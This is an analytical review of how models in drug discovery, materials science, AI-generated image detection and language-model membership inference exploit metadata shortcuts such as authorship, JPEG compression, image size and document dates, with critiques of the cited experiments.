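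4. Train a second model to predict the label from these probabilities, without the structure. With drug data it also needs to know the protein, because a compound may act on one protein and not on another.
5. Train a third model on the structure in the usual way, and compare its score with the second model's on the same test data.

Suppose the first model gives a compound a 70% chance of coming from laboratory A, 20% from laboratory B and 10% from elsewhere. Of the compounds tested against the protein in question, 60% of A's were active, as were 10% of B's and 25% of everyone else's. The second model can then estimate the chance of activity as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 47%.

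### Results for 1,815 authors

Blevins and Quigley kept the 1,815 authors who had more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules in ChEMBL. They described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small arrangements of atoms it contains. Their models were sets of decision trees, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They split the data by scaffold, the core of rings and links left after removing a molecule's side chains, so that no scaffold was in both the training and the test data.

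The model's first guess at the author was right 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included a correct author 60% of the time. Five guesses based only on how often each author appears would include a correct one 0.15% of the time. Naming any of a paper's authors counted as correct, which made the task somewhat easier. Some styles were very distinctive. The first guess was right for 75.5% of the test molecules from Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose laboratory makes large ring-shaped molecules that act on melanocortin receptors.

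In the second stage, the label was whether a compound acted on a protein at a concentration of one micromolar or less, which was true of about a quarter of the compound-protein pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random splits. Average precision measures how well a model places active compounds at the top of its ranking, and random guessing scores about 0.25.

| Information given to the model | AUC | Average precision |
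|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 ± 0.079 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 ± 0.107 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 ± 0.107 |
| All of these except weight | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 ± 0.111 |

The AUCs from author probabilities and from structure differ by 0.004, while each varies by about 0.065 from split to split. Some splits are probably harder for every model, so the gap may vary less than the scores, but Blevins and Quigley do not report it for each split. The model given the structure was also weak, so matching its AUC of 0.656 does not show that author probabilities could match a much better model.

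Some proteins have a larger share of active compounds on record than others, so interpreting the 0.652 requires a baseline that uses the protein alone. The first row of the table seems to show that the protein adds little, but the paper's appendix says the model in that row used only molecular weight. If the appendix is right, an unknown part of the 0.652 comes from the protein.

The team also trained the author model once and reused its output in all five splits. Many of the second stage's test molecules had therefore probably been in the author model's training data, so its predictions for them should be more accurate than for new molecules.

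### What the author probabilities contain

The author probabilities are calculated from the structure and retain much of the information in it. Blevins and Quigley picked random bits from a shorter, 512-bit fingerprint and trained a logistic regression to predict each one from the author probabilities, with a median AUC of about 0.9.

They conclude that public data cover such a narrow range of chemists' styles that you can infer most of a molecule's structure from whose work it resembles. But this result also weakens their main argument, because a list of 1,815 numbers from which one can recover most structural features is a compressed description of the molecule. If a compound gets high probabilities for three laboratories that make ring-shaped peptides, it is probably a ring-shaped peptide, and the second model can use that as chemical information.

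The experiment therefore shows that author probabilities preserve about as much useful information as a simple model gets from the fingerprint. It does not show whether a normal model relies on authorship or on something else, such as similarity to training molecules. The University of Bonn (2023) reported that six neural networks for predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein relied mainly on memorized training molecules similar to the one being tested, largely regardless of the protein. Since similar molecules often come from the same laboratory, this reliance would produce much the same scores as an author shortcut.

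One argument Blevins and Quigley offer against similarity as the explanation is that, by the standard measure, two molecules by the same author are on average barely more alike than two by different authors. Owl Posting takes this as a sign that the usual similarity checks cannot catch the author signal. But an average over all pairs can hide close matches. If a laboratory has worked on ten equally large series of molecules, about nine in ten of its pairs combine molecules from different series. Each molecule can still have dozens of close relatives by the same author, and a few are enough for a classifier.

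As one control, researchers could sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by structure alone and repeat the test with group probabilities in place of author probabilities. If the group probabilities did equally well, authorship would have no special role. As a second control, researchers could give the second model each molecule's true authors, an input that wouldn't directly describe the molecule itself.

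Blevins and Quigley founded Leash Bio, which makes and tests molecules in bulk to train its own models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that public data are flawed. But they have published their code and processed data, so others can run such controls.

### Five materials tasks

*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) applied the test to materials science, where laboratories also specialise. Some materials are even named after the place they were first made, such as UiO-66, from the University of Oslo. The first model predicted the authors, journal and year of publication from a material's composition or structure, and the second predicted the material's performance from the first model's output. Unlike Blevins and Quigley, Jablonka retrained the first model for each split, so it never trained on the test materials.

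Two tasks were about metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The others were about solar cells made with perovskites (a family of crystals that absorb light well), light-emitting molecules for displays, and battery materials.

| Task | Entries | Result using predicted metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks: among the 10% most heat-stable? | 3,131 | accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 from structure |
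| Frameworks: stable when solvent is removed? | 2,179 | accuracy 0.655, above the baseline but below the model using structure |
| Solar cells: among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 from composition |
| Emitters: wavelength of the light | 2,119 | error between those of the usual model and the baseline |
| Batteries: capacity | 33,701 | no better than always predicting the mean |

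The results for heat stability and solar cells are the weakest evidence, although they look the most striking. The task is to predict whether a material is in the top 10%, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. The paper's baseline instead predicts "yes" for a random 10% of the materials, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. An accuracy of 0.90 therefore beats the paper's baseline but is no better than always predicting "no".

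About 313 of the 3,131 frameworks are in the top 10%. The second model's accuracy of 0.901 therefore means that its correct "yes" answers outnumbered its false alarms by only about three. For the model using structure, which had an accuracy of 0.923, the difference was about 72. On the solar cells, neither model did better than always answering "no", so their near-identical scores do not show that they learned the same thing, or that either learned anything.

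Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for these two tasks, and Jablonka's other metrics show smaller effects. The paper states that the effect for heat stability is smaller or absent under another metric, or when the model predicts the exact temperature at which a framework decomposes. The solar-cell result also depends on the metric.

The result for stability after solvent removal is better evidence, although its headline figure is less impressive. Predicted metadata beat the simple baselines on every metric and came close to structure on some, such as precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are correct).

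For the emitters, Jablonka also gave the second model the true authors, journals and years, and it did about as well as with the predicted ones. The metadata themselves must therefore help to predict the wavelength, which counts against the objection that predicted metadata are just a compressed description of the chemistry. However, a paper often reports several related compounds, and Jablonka's random split could put some in the training set and others in the test set. Authors, journal and year together can almost identify a paper, so the model may have relied on the wavelengths of other compounds from the same paper.

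For batteries, the first model still predicted the year better than the baseline and had some success with authors and journals, but none of this helped to predict capacity. Jablonka concludes that such shortcuts depend on the dataset and are not inevitable. The null result also shows that predicted metadata do not always preserve the chemistry that matters for the label. In this case, the guesses about authors may have been too poor to carry much information of any kind.

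### Holding out authors or periods

Blevins and Quigley recommend author-disjoint splits, which keep all of an author's compounds in either the training or the test data, but they did not run one. On such a split, a model cannot identify a test molecule's author and predict from that author's other compounds. If the model scored as well as on an ordinary split, it would not need to identify individual authors to reach that score.

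Co-authorship makes these splits awkward. If A has published with B, and B with C, the work of all three must stay on the same side of the split, and such chains could link much of the database into one group. Splitting by senior author would be more practical, though some collaborators would then appear on both sides.

A time-based split trains on older data and tests on newer data, which is closer to how people use a model. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets aside 274,541 ChEMBL molecules from after a 2020 cutoff and splits the earlier ones by scaffold. But a time-based split does not remove the author shortcut, because a laboratory that published a series of compounds in 2019 may well have continued it in 2021.

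The right split depends on the intended use. Owl Posting points out that a model that recognises familiar styles may suit a company seeking close variants of an existing drug. Such a model is less useful for molecules from a laboratory or computer program that does not work in any of those styles.

If the score falls on either kind of split, the cause is hard to identify, because new authors and later periods also bring new chemistry. A competition that Leash Bio ran in 2024 shows that new chemistry can be enough. The company had combined chemical building blocks into 133 million molecules and tested them on three proteins. On test molecules with different building blocks and cores, the winning model did no better than chance. No chemist had designed these molecules one by one, so the model had no individual styles to rely on in the first place. (The training molecules were also less varied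 than their number suggests, which may partly explain the failure.)

The database behind Jablonka's solar-cell task has been used for a time-based test. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) trained one model on devices published up to 2018 and another on devices from all years, then tested both on 1,000 devices from 2022 to 2025. Each model received only the proportions of the ions in the perovskite. According to FAIRmat's *Case Study*, the notebook for this analysis, the average error was 6.49 percentage points of efficiency for the model trained on older devices and 4.63 for the one trained on all years. Training on only 100 older devices already gave an error of 6.75 points, so adding more old data hardly helped.

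A date shortcut could contribute to this gap. Between the two periods, the average share of methylammonium ions fell from 80% to 27%, while that of formamidinium ions rose from 14% to 56%. A model trained on all years could treat formamidinium as a sign that a device is recent and therefore efficient. But the new compositions may themselves be better, and manufacturing has also improved. Shabih and colleagues found that the typical voltage loss fell by about 25 millivolts a year. The model trained on all years had a further advantage because its training data included other devices from the same papers as the test devices.

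The band gap, the minimum energy needed to free an electron in the material, depends mainly on composition and much less on how well someone built the device. In the same test on the band gap, the model trained on older data again had a much larger error, 0.066 electronvolts compared with 0.044. This suggests that new chemistry can make predictions on newer data much less accurate, so a drop in accuracy of this size is not good evidence of a date shortcut.

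### Separating authorship from new chemistry

Researchers can partly separate these causes by measuring how new the test compounds are. Cropsal and Mercado (2026), in *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?*, did this for models that use a compound's structure to predict whether it will visibly change human cells without killing many of them. One network, CLOOME, had an AUC of 0.571 on compounds absent from its training data. It scored 0.707 and 0.694 on two other splits, whose test data included compounds from an earlier stage of its training.

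To check whether the first test set was harder, Cropsal and Mercado measured the similarity between each test compound and its nearest neighbour in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.49 for the first test set and 0.48 and 0.51 for the others, so new chemistry could not explain the drop. The fault was duplication, but the same check would work for an author-disjoint split. Researchers would compare molecules by authors who appear in the training data with molecules by authors who don't, choosing molecules that are equally similar to the training data and involve the same proteins.

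Using a much larger collection, Cropsal and Mercado also tested models on whole laboratories kept out of the training data. They warn that the laboratories differ in their compounds, experimental conditions and share of active compounds, so this split tests the effect of all three differences together. They had already set aside one laboratory that used a specially chosen set of compounds at a lower dose. In that laboratory, 23% of the compounds were active, compared with about 10% elsewhere, so recognising its compounds would have helped a model predict the label.

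Comparing compounds within single papers would avoid most of the problem of new chemistry. Researchers would take the compounds that one paper reports for one protein and check whether the model ranks the active ones above the inactive ones. These compounds share the same authors, journal and year, so the model cannot use that metadata to rank them. The compounds in a series may differ by only a few atoms, so even a sound model would probably lose some accuracy. But if a model scores well across the whole database and close to 0.5 (chance) within papers, it has probably learned more about which laboratories work on which proteins than about what makes a molecule bind.

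## Real and AI-generated images: file format and compression

Researchers can recompress an image without changing what it shows, so they can test directly whether a model relies on traces of a file's history. Many such tests concern detectors that learn to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. The photographs usually come from the web as JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding detail, while researchers usually save the generated images as PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly. A detector can therefore score well by recognising JPEG compression.

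*GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the largest datasets for detecting AI-generated images, with 1,331,167 photographs from ImageNet and 1,350,000 images from eight generators. A standard network trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 99.9% accurate on new images from the same generator, but only 54.9% accurate on images from Midjourney, where guessing would give 50%.

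*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) points out that the photographs in GenImage are JPEGs of many sizes, while the generated images are uncompressed squares 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide. The paper lists five other datasets with a similar difference in compression. The problem is older than image generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers noticed in 2013 that a dataset of doctored photographs used different JPEG qualities for doctored and untouched images.

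### What JPEG leaves in the pixels

JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. If the number is 10, a strength of 37 becomes 4 in the file and 40 when someone opens the image. A strength of 4 becomes 0, and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger numbers. JPEG can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which is called chroma subsampling.

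JPEG compression rounds the strengths of the patterns that make up each block, leaves faint edges between blocks and removes fine detail. *FAIR* (2026) notes that the blocking becomes severe at low quality. Converting a JPEG to PNG preserves these traces because PNG stores the damaged pixels exactly, so a .png extension does not rule out earlier JPEG compression. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) had to exclude one generator's images from its tests because the supposed PNG files were really JPEGs.

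Real and generated images can differ in compression even when all of them are JPEGs. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 faces, all JPEGs. They later checked 250 images from each class and found that all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces another, so the file header alone was enough to identify the label. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on these faces but did no better than chance on 80 screenshots. The team could not tell whether it failed because a compression cue was missing or because the images were unfamiliar.

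### Compressing both classes

Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage and then compressed the test images as JPEGs. This mostly affected the generated images, since the photographs were already JPEGs. Average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators fell from about 67% to 53.9% at quality 95, which causes hardly any visible damage, and to 50.6% at quality 80. Nearly all the new errors were generated images that the detectors now classified as real.

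That could happen even if the detectors had never learned anything about JPEG. Generators leave faint patterns in their images, and compression may erase them, so even a sound detector would start to miss generated images. The team therefore also tested the effect of compression on real photographs of faces saved as PNG. Photographs contain no generator patterns, so if compression makes a detector more likely to classify them as real, the loss of those patterns cannot be the reason.

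| Compression of the photographs | Correctly recognised as real |
|---|---|
| None (PNG) | 80.45% |
| Quality 95 | 94.84% |
| Quality 90 | 98.93% |
| Quality 80 | 99.95% |
| Quality 60 | 100.0% |

These figures are for the detector trained on Midjourney images, and they do not rule out one other explanation. The detector may have misclassified some fine natural texture as a generator's patterns. Compression would remove that texture too, reducing false alarms even if the detector did not respond to JPEG artifacts.

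Ricker and colleagues closed this gap by controlling the training data. They trained the same kind of detector three times on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only which class they compressed. Each detector gives an image a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The table shows how much compressing the test images changed the average score, over a range of quality levels.

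| Compressed during training | Change for photographs | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 |

If compression only removes evidence that a detector uses, the scores of both classes move towards the middle of the scale, so the two changes have opposite signs and roughly cancel out. If the detector has learned to treat compression as a sign of one class, both scores move in the same direction. In this experiment, that direction depended on which class had been compressed in training, so compression does not make every detector more likely to classify images as real.

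Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors, and each showed bias under at least one of the changes they tried. Two of them, AIDE and SPAI, gave clearly lower scores to compressed images, both real and AI-generated. On one pair of datasets, AIDE's accuracy and AUC rose on average under compression, so a normal robustness test would have made it look better. The team suggests that both detectors rely on fine detail, which JPEG alters. AIDE's training data may be another reason, because it combines ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the same combination as in GenImage.

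### Size, and retraining on balanced data

Image size gives detectors a second shortcut. The standard network in GenImage resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph about 450 pixels wide shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel generated image shrinks only slightly, and the traces left by resizing depend on the amount of shrinking. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. For example, the detector trained on 128-pixel BigGAN images recognised most photographs as real, except very small ones.

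To remove the difference in compression, the team trained new detectors on only the photographs saved at quality 96 and an equal number of generated images compressed to the same quality. Average accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60 the gain was smaller, from 50.6% to 55.1%.

They then balanced image size as well, by restricting the training data to photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels and images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel output. This reduced the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Balancing size lowered accuracy by about seven points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, a generator with the same image size. They conclude that the shared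 size had inflated the earlier result.

Removing the two shortcuts may not account for all of the 11-point gain. The researchers also balanced the subjects of the images, changed the cropping, and compressed the PNG test images to quality 96 so that the new detectors would not be tested on an unfamiliar format.

Every generator's images in GenImage are uncompressed, so a detector that flagged every image without JPEG traces would do well on all eight generators. Grommelt and colleagues had therefore expected this shortcut to help with new generators, but the original detectors did poorly. One of their explanations, which they did not test, is that diffusion models, the type behind seven of the eight generators, imitate the JPEG traces in their own training images. A detector may then learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which would not transfer well to other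 generators.

### Giving both classes the same file history

The simplest remedy is to save all images in the same way. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) converts all its images to JPEG with identical quantisation tables. The final save is then the same for real and generated images, but photographs that were already JPEGs have been compressed twice. Grommelt and colleagues raise the same objection to the common precaution of compressing training images at random, because a second compression changes an image again. Their own training set avoids the problem because it contains only images compressed at quality 96.

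Another option is to avoid JPEG altogether. *RIGID* (2024) attributes the DIRE detector's excellent published results to photographs being saved as JPEG and generated images as PNG. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) keeps this split in its main experiments, but also retrains its detector on PNG files alone. The retrained detector remained accurate on PNG and on JPEG at qualities 95 and 75. This suggests that it does not rely on the format difference, as long as the PNG photographs had not been JPEGs earlier.

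Guillaro and colleagues instead made each generated image from a real photograph. They gave 51,517 photographs to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally fills in a missing part of a picture, but marked no part as missing, so it redrew the whole picture with the same content. For more variety, they also used it to replace objects in the photographs, sometimes restoring the original background afterwards. During training they used large crops instead of resized images, because resizing can wash out the faint patterns a generator leaves.

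Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on real and generated images, over ten test sets. A detector trained on images generated from captions scored 61.9%. Training on redrawn photographs instead raised this to 81.4%, and the full method, called B-Free, reached 96.4%. The best of 15 earlier detectors scored 75.6%. Matching the content and varying the objects probably accounts for much of the gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of file format. But B-Free also scored 89.3% on a version of GenImage whose generated images had been compressed to about the same quality as the photographs, so the difference in format could not have helped much there.

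Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, argue that a photograph and its redrawn copy still differ in fine detail. JPEG compression has removed some of this detail from the photograph, and the generator adds new detail when it redraws the picture, so a detector can learn that rich detail means "generated". They tested this on photographs that had only passed through the part of Stable Diffusion that encodes and rebuilds images. An existing detector flagged 93% of these copies, but far fewer after the team removed a little of the finest detail. Removing it may also have erased some of the generator's real patterns, though Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole drop. To correct the difference, they copy the finest detail from the photograph into the rebuilt version, then blend the two images.

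The objection is sound in principle, but it seems to matter little for B-Free in practice. Guillaro and colleagues also compressed images at random during training. Ricker and colleagues found that B-Free's scores were stable under light and moderate JPEG compression on one pair of datasets, but less stable on a second pair, especially for generated images.

Format differences can distort a test even if the detector never trained on the dataset. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, examined a method that passes an image through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder and measures how much it changes, which should be less for generated images. On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version of the method had an AUC of 0.740, which rose to 0.762 after the researchers compressed all the images to quality 50. File format confounds this apparent improvement,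 because the photographs were already JPEGs and further compression affected them less than it did the generated images.

When Zhou and Wang saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it further, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN's small images. The other three versions of the method had shown no such rise. Without further compression, saving all the images the same way changed the AUC by at most 0.01. The difference in format therefore barely affected the main result, but it made the robustness test misleading.

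A difference in format does not always become a shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) compared networks trained on real and generated videos compressed with two different methods with networks trained on videos that all used one method. The difference in accuracy was negligible for all but one network.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

Experiments with GenImage compare a strong correlation with a weak one. Stojnić and colleagues varied the strength in steps, which shows whether a stronger correlation makes a model more sensitive to the traces. They studied ordinary object recognition and used two measures from Ramos and colleagues.

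Metadata prediction measures how accurately a simple classifier can predict processing or camera settings from a network's output. With six JPEG settings, random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A high score does not show that a setting affects what the network recognises.

Semantic distraction measures how much JPEG compression affects classification based on a network's representations of images. Researchers classify a test image by finding the training images that the network represents most similarly. In the helpful arrangement, training images of the same class have the test image's JPEG setting and all other classes have a different one. In the misleading arrangement, the other classes have the test image's setting and its own class has a different one. Semantic distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements, so a network that ignored compression would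 score 0.

Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave networks one photo and tested whether they could find its match from the other type of camera among wrong photos. One network was almost perfect when the wrong photos came from the same type of camera as the match, but was right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the given photo. Networks trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, were the most affected by camera type.

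In Stojnić and colleagues' main experiment, the 22 JPEG settings combined 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two ways of storing colour. Cramér's V roughly equalled the share of images that received their class's own setting (about 0.8 for a share of 80%). As that share rose, distraction increased and the networks became better at identifying JPEG settings. They also became better at identifying resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. The networks had apparently learned to detect faint pixel patterns in general. The researchers found the same trend when they tied 13 degrees of resizing to the classes, and with other network designs.

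This is strong evidence that the correlation causes the sensitivity, because the pictures and the set of possible settings stayed the same and only the assignment changed. It is less certain that the weak natural correlations in ImageNet also cause it. With the share at 0, a network could barely identify JPEG settings, while one trained on the original ImageNet identified them better. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the natural correlations matter, but the first network had also seen every class in all 22 settings, which tends to make a network ignore compression.

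Another of their results fits this alternative. They trained a network on images from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting, so compression could not predict the class. The network still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training images, along with the links between those traces and particular subjects. Another possibility is that networks pick up compression by default and need varied examples to learn to ignore it.

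### Camera settings in captioned images

The same team looked for the effect in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. About 40 million images in the version they used still had camera data in their files. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and gave each image a metadata label that combined the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity. They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each.

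- The baseline set was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between metadata and topic.
- For the stronger correlation (0.396), they kept only images from the 40 most common topics for each metadata label.
- For the weaker correlation (0.166), they evened out the topics within each label.

Networks trained on the stronger set were consistently more distracted by camera type and were the worst at recognising objects, while those trained on the weaker set tended to be less distracted and were the best. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern. Stojnić and colleagues consider distraction the more important measure, which is reasonable because it shows whether the traces interfere with recognition. But the three sets necessarily contained different pictures, and restricting each label to 40 topics may have made the training data less varied. The LAION results therefore support the ImageNet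 experiment but would be less convincing alone.

### Making networks less sensitive

Augmentation, which means altering training images at random, can reduce a network's sensitivity to faint pixel patterns. Blurring images, shifting their colours or removing colour makes these patterns less reliable clues. Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks with and without such changes. Augmentation greatly reduced both how well processing settings could be predicted and how much they interfered with the networks' performance, but its effect on the prediction of camera properties was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation cannot fully explain why some networks are less sensitive than others, because SigLIP, another network trained on captions, contains less information about JPEG than similar networks even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

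Adversarial removal is applied to an already trained network. Stojnić and colleagues added one layer that transforms the network's output, and trained it in alternating rounds with a classifier. The classifier learned to identify the JPEG setting from the transformed output, while the layer learned to make the classifier's predictions uncertain and keep the transformed output close to the original. The table shows the effect of both methods on a network trained on ImageNet.

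| | Neither | Augmentation | Adversarial layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Manufacturer identified (guessing: 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by camera type, in points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

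The adversarial layer was trained only on JPEG settings, yet it also made the manufacturer harder to identify. Traces of the metadata remain even with both methods, and the classifiers in these tests were simple, so a more complex one might recover more. In this table, recognition falls by one point with the adversarial layer and by 1.7 points with both methods. Stojnić and colleagues write that the layer maintains or slightly improves recognition, which may be true of the large published networks they tested.

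Augmentation improved recognition on unusual test images, for instance from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This does not prove that removing metadata traces caused the improvement, because sketches have little or no colour and a network trained on colourless images should recognise them better anyway.

### When sensitivity helps

Sensitivity to faint pixel patterns can help a model detect generated images. Ramos and colleagues suspected this is why CLIP works well as a detector without special training. Stojnić and colleagues tested the idea with their ImageNet networks, comparing each new image with the most similar example of known origin. The network trained on the original ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, not much better than guessing. Networks trained with strong correlations between JPEG settings and classes did better.

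The team concludes that attention to low-level detail helps to separate generated images from real ones. But they followed the test procedure of an earlier study whose dataset, according to Grommelt and colleagues, contains photographs in JPEG format and generated images in PNG. A network that is more sensitive to JPEG compression would have an advantage on such data even if it could not recognise any generator's patterns. Repeating the comparison on photographs and generated images with the same compression history would show how much of the advantage remains.

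## Was this text in the training data? Document dates as the answer

Researchers testing membership inference have often used a document's date to define the label, whereas in the earlier cases the date only happened to vary with it. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. For language models, a common test treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as "members" and later texts as "non-members", so anyone who can estimate when a text was written can guess the label. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did this on eight published evaluation sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They beat the best reported attacks on all eight without querying a model, though sometimes only slightly.

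Membership in the training data can matter for privacy, for instance if it reveals that a hospital's model was trained on someone's medical record. Authors and publishers suing AI companies want to show that the companies used their work. People who test models need to know whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, because it could then answer them from memory. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found that early work was mostly about privacy, while newer work is increasingly about copyright and test contamination.

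### How the date became the label

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so the simplest attack flags any text with a high average probability. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the probabilities of only the least probable tokens.

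Researchers often report the AUC, but Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average scores do not show whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, for example, its true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly flags, which would be 1% for random guessing.

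A sound test requires choosing at random which texts go into the training data. That is easy with a small model, but few researchers can afford to train a large language model for this purpose, and developers often keep their training data secret. The paper that introduced Min-K% Prob therefore used WikiMIA, a new test set built from Wikipedia pages about events. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 or later, so it can be used with any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten later attacks tested on WikiMIA or other sets collected after the target model was trained.

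If a model's training data ended in 2020, the model will probably give a low probability to an account of a 2023 election, since it has no data about the campaign. It will give a higher probability to an account of a 2014 election, even if that account was not in its training data, because many other pages described the same events. The attack's score therefore depends partly on the document's date.

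### Guessing without the model

Das and colleagues call their methods blind baselines. These methods resemble metadata-only baselines but must recover the date from the text. The simplest extracts all dates mentioned in a text and predicts "member" if the latest is early enough. The second is a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. The third searches for short phrases that are much more common in members, then flags every text that contains one. The team tested the last two methods on texts they had not used to find the telltale words and phrases.

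| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv (research papers) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
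| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (old books) | members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, dates alone were enough to find 52.3% of the members. Counting words worked better, as the table shows. Meeus and colleagues independently ran a similar test and found that the most useful words were years. In BookMIA, the most useful words included fragments such as "didn" and "hadn", because the formatting of contractions had changed.

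The evidence is weaker for some of the other sets. Three of the margins are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg set and two of the arXiv sets from published descriptions. On BookMIA, the blind AUC fell to 0.803 when the word classifier was tested only on authors absent from its training data, which is far above chance but below the published attack's 0.880. The members of BookMIA were books that GPT-3 was known to have memorised, so part of the attack's score may reflect real detection of membership.

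### Imperfect copies and outliers

Das and colleagues identify two causes besides the date of writing. One is that researchers can rarely repeat exactly the procedure that produced the training data. The makers of the Gutenberg set knew that dates could be a problem, so they used only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But they overlooked the date each book was added to Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The members were added before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In the meantime, the library had changed links ending in ".htm" to ".html" in the standard text at the start of its files.

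Removing the standard text helps only partly. Using only the books' text, Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the best attack. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, and their word classifier still had an AUC of 0.889. The books added later contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

The other cause is outliers that remain recognisable after filtering. In LAION-MI, a test set for image generators, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English from other languages. The makers then selected images so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But the translation program could not produce certain characters. One kind of space occurred in 0.3% of member captions and in no non-member captions. By combining many such rare clues, Das and colleagues identified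 8.9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. If the remaining captions were indistinguishable, the AUC would be only about 0.54, so a check based on averages could easily miss the problem.

### What the blind scores prove

A high score on these sets is not evidence that an attack detects membership, because the label can be predicted from the text alone. There is also direct evidence that attacks respond to when the text was written. The two "temporal" sets were built to demonstrate this problem. When their non-members were drawn from later and later periods while the members stayed fixed, the attacks' scores rose, although the model's memory of the members could not have changed. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes that Min-K% Prob distinguishes between time periods rather than between members and non-members.

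Das and colleagues also say the published attacks perform "worse than chance". This goes too far, because most of their own methods learned from labelled examples of members and non-members, while an attack such as Min-K% Prob needs none. The blind scores also don't show that membership is undetectable. A model may well have memorised some of the older texts, but a set split by date cannot separate memorisation from the effect of time.

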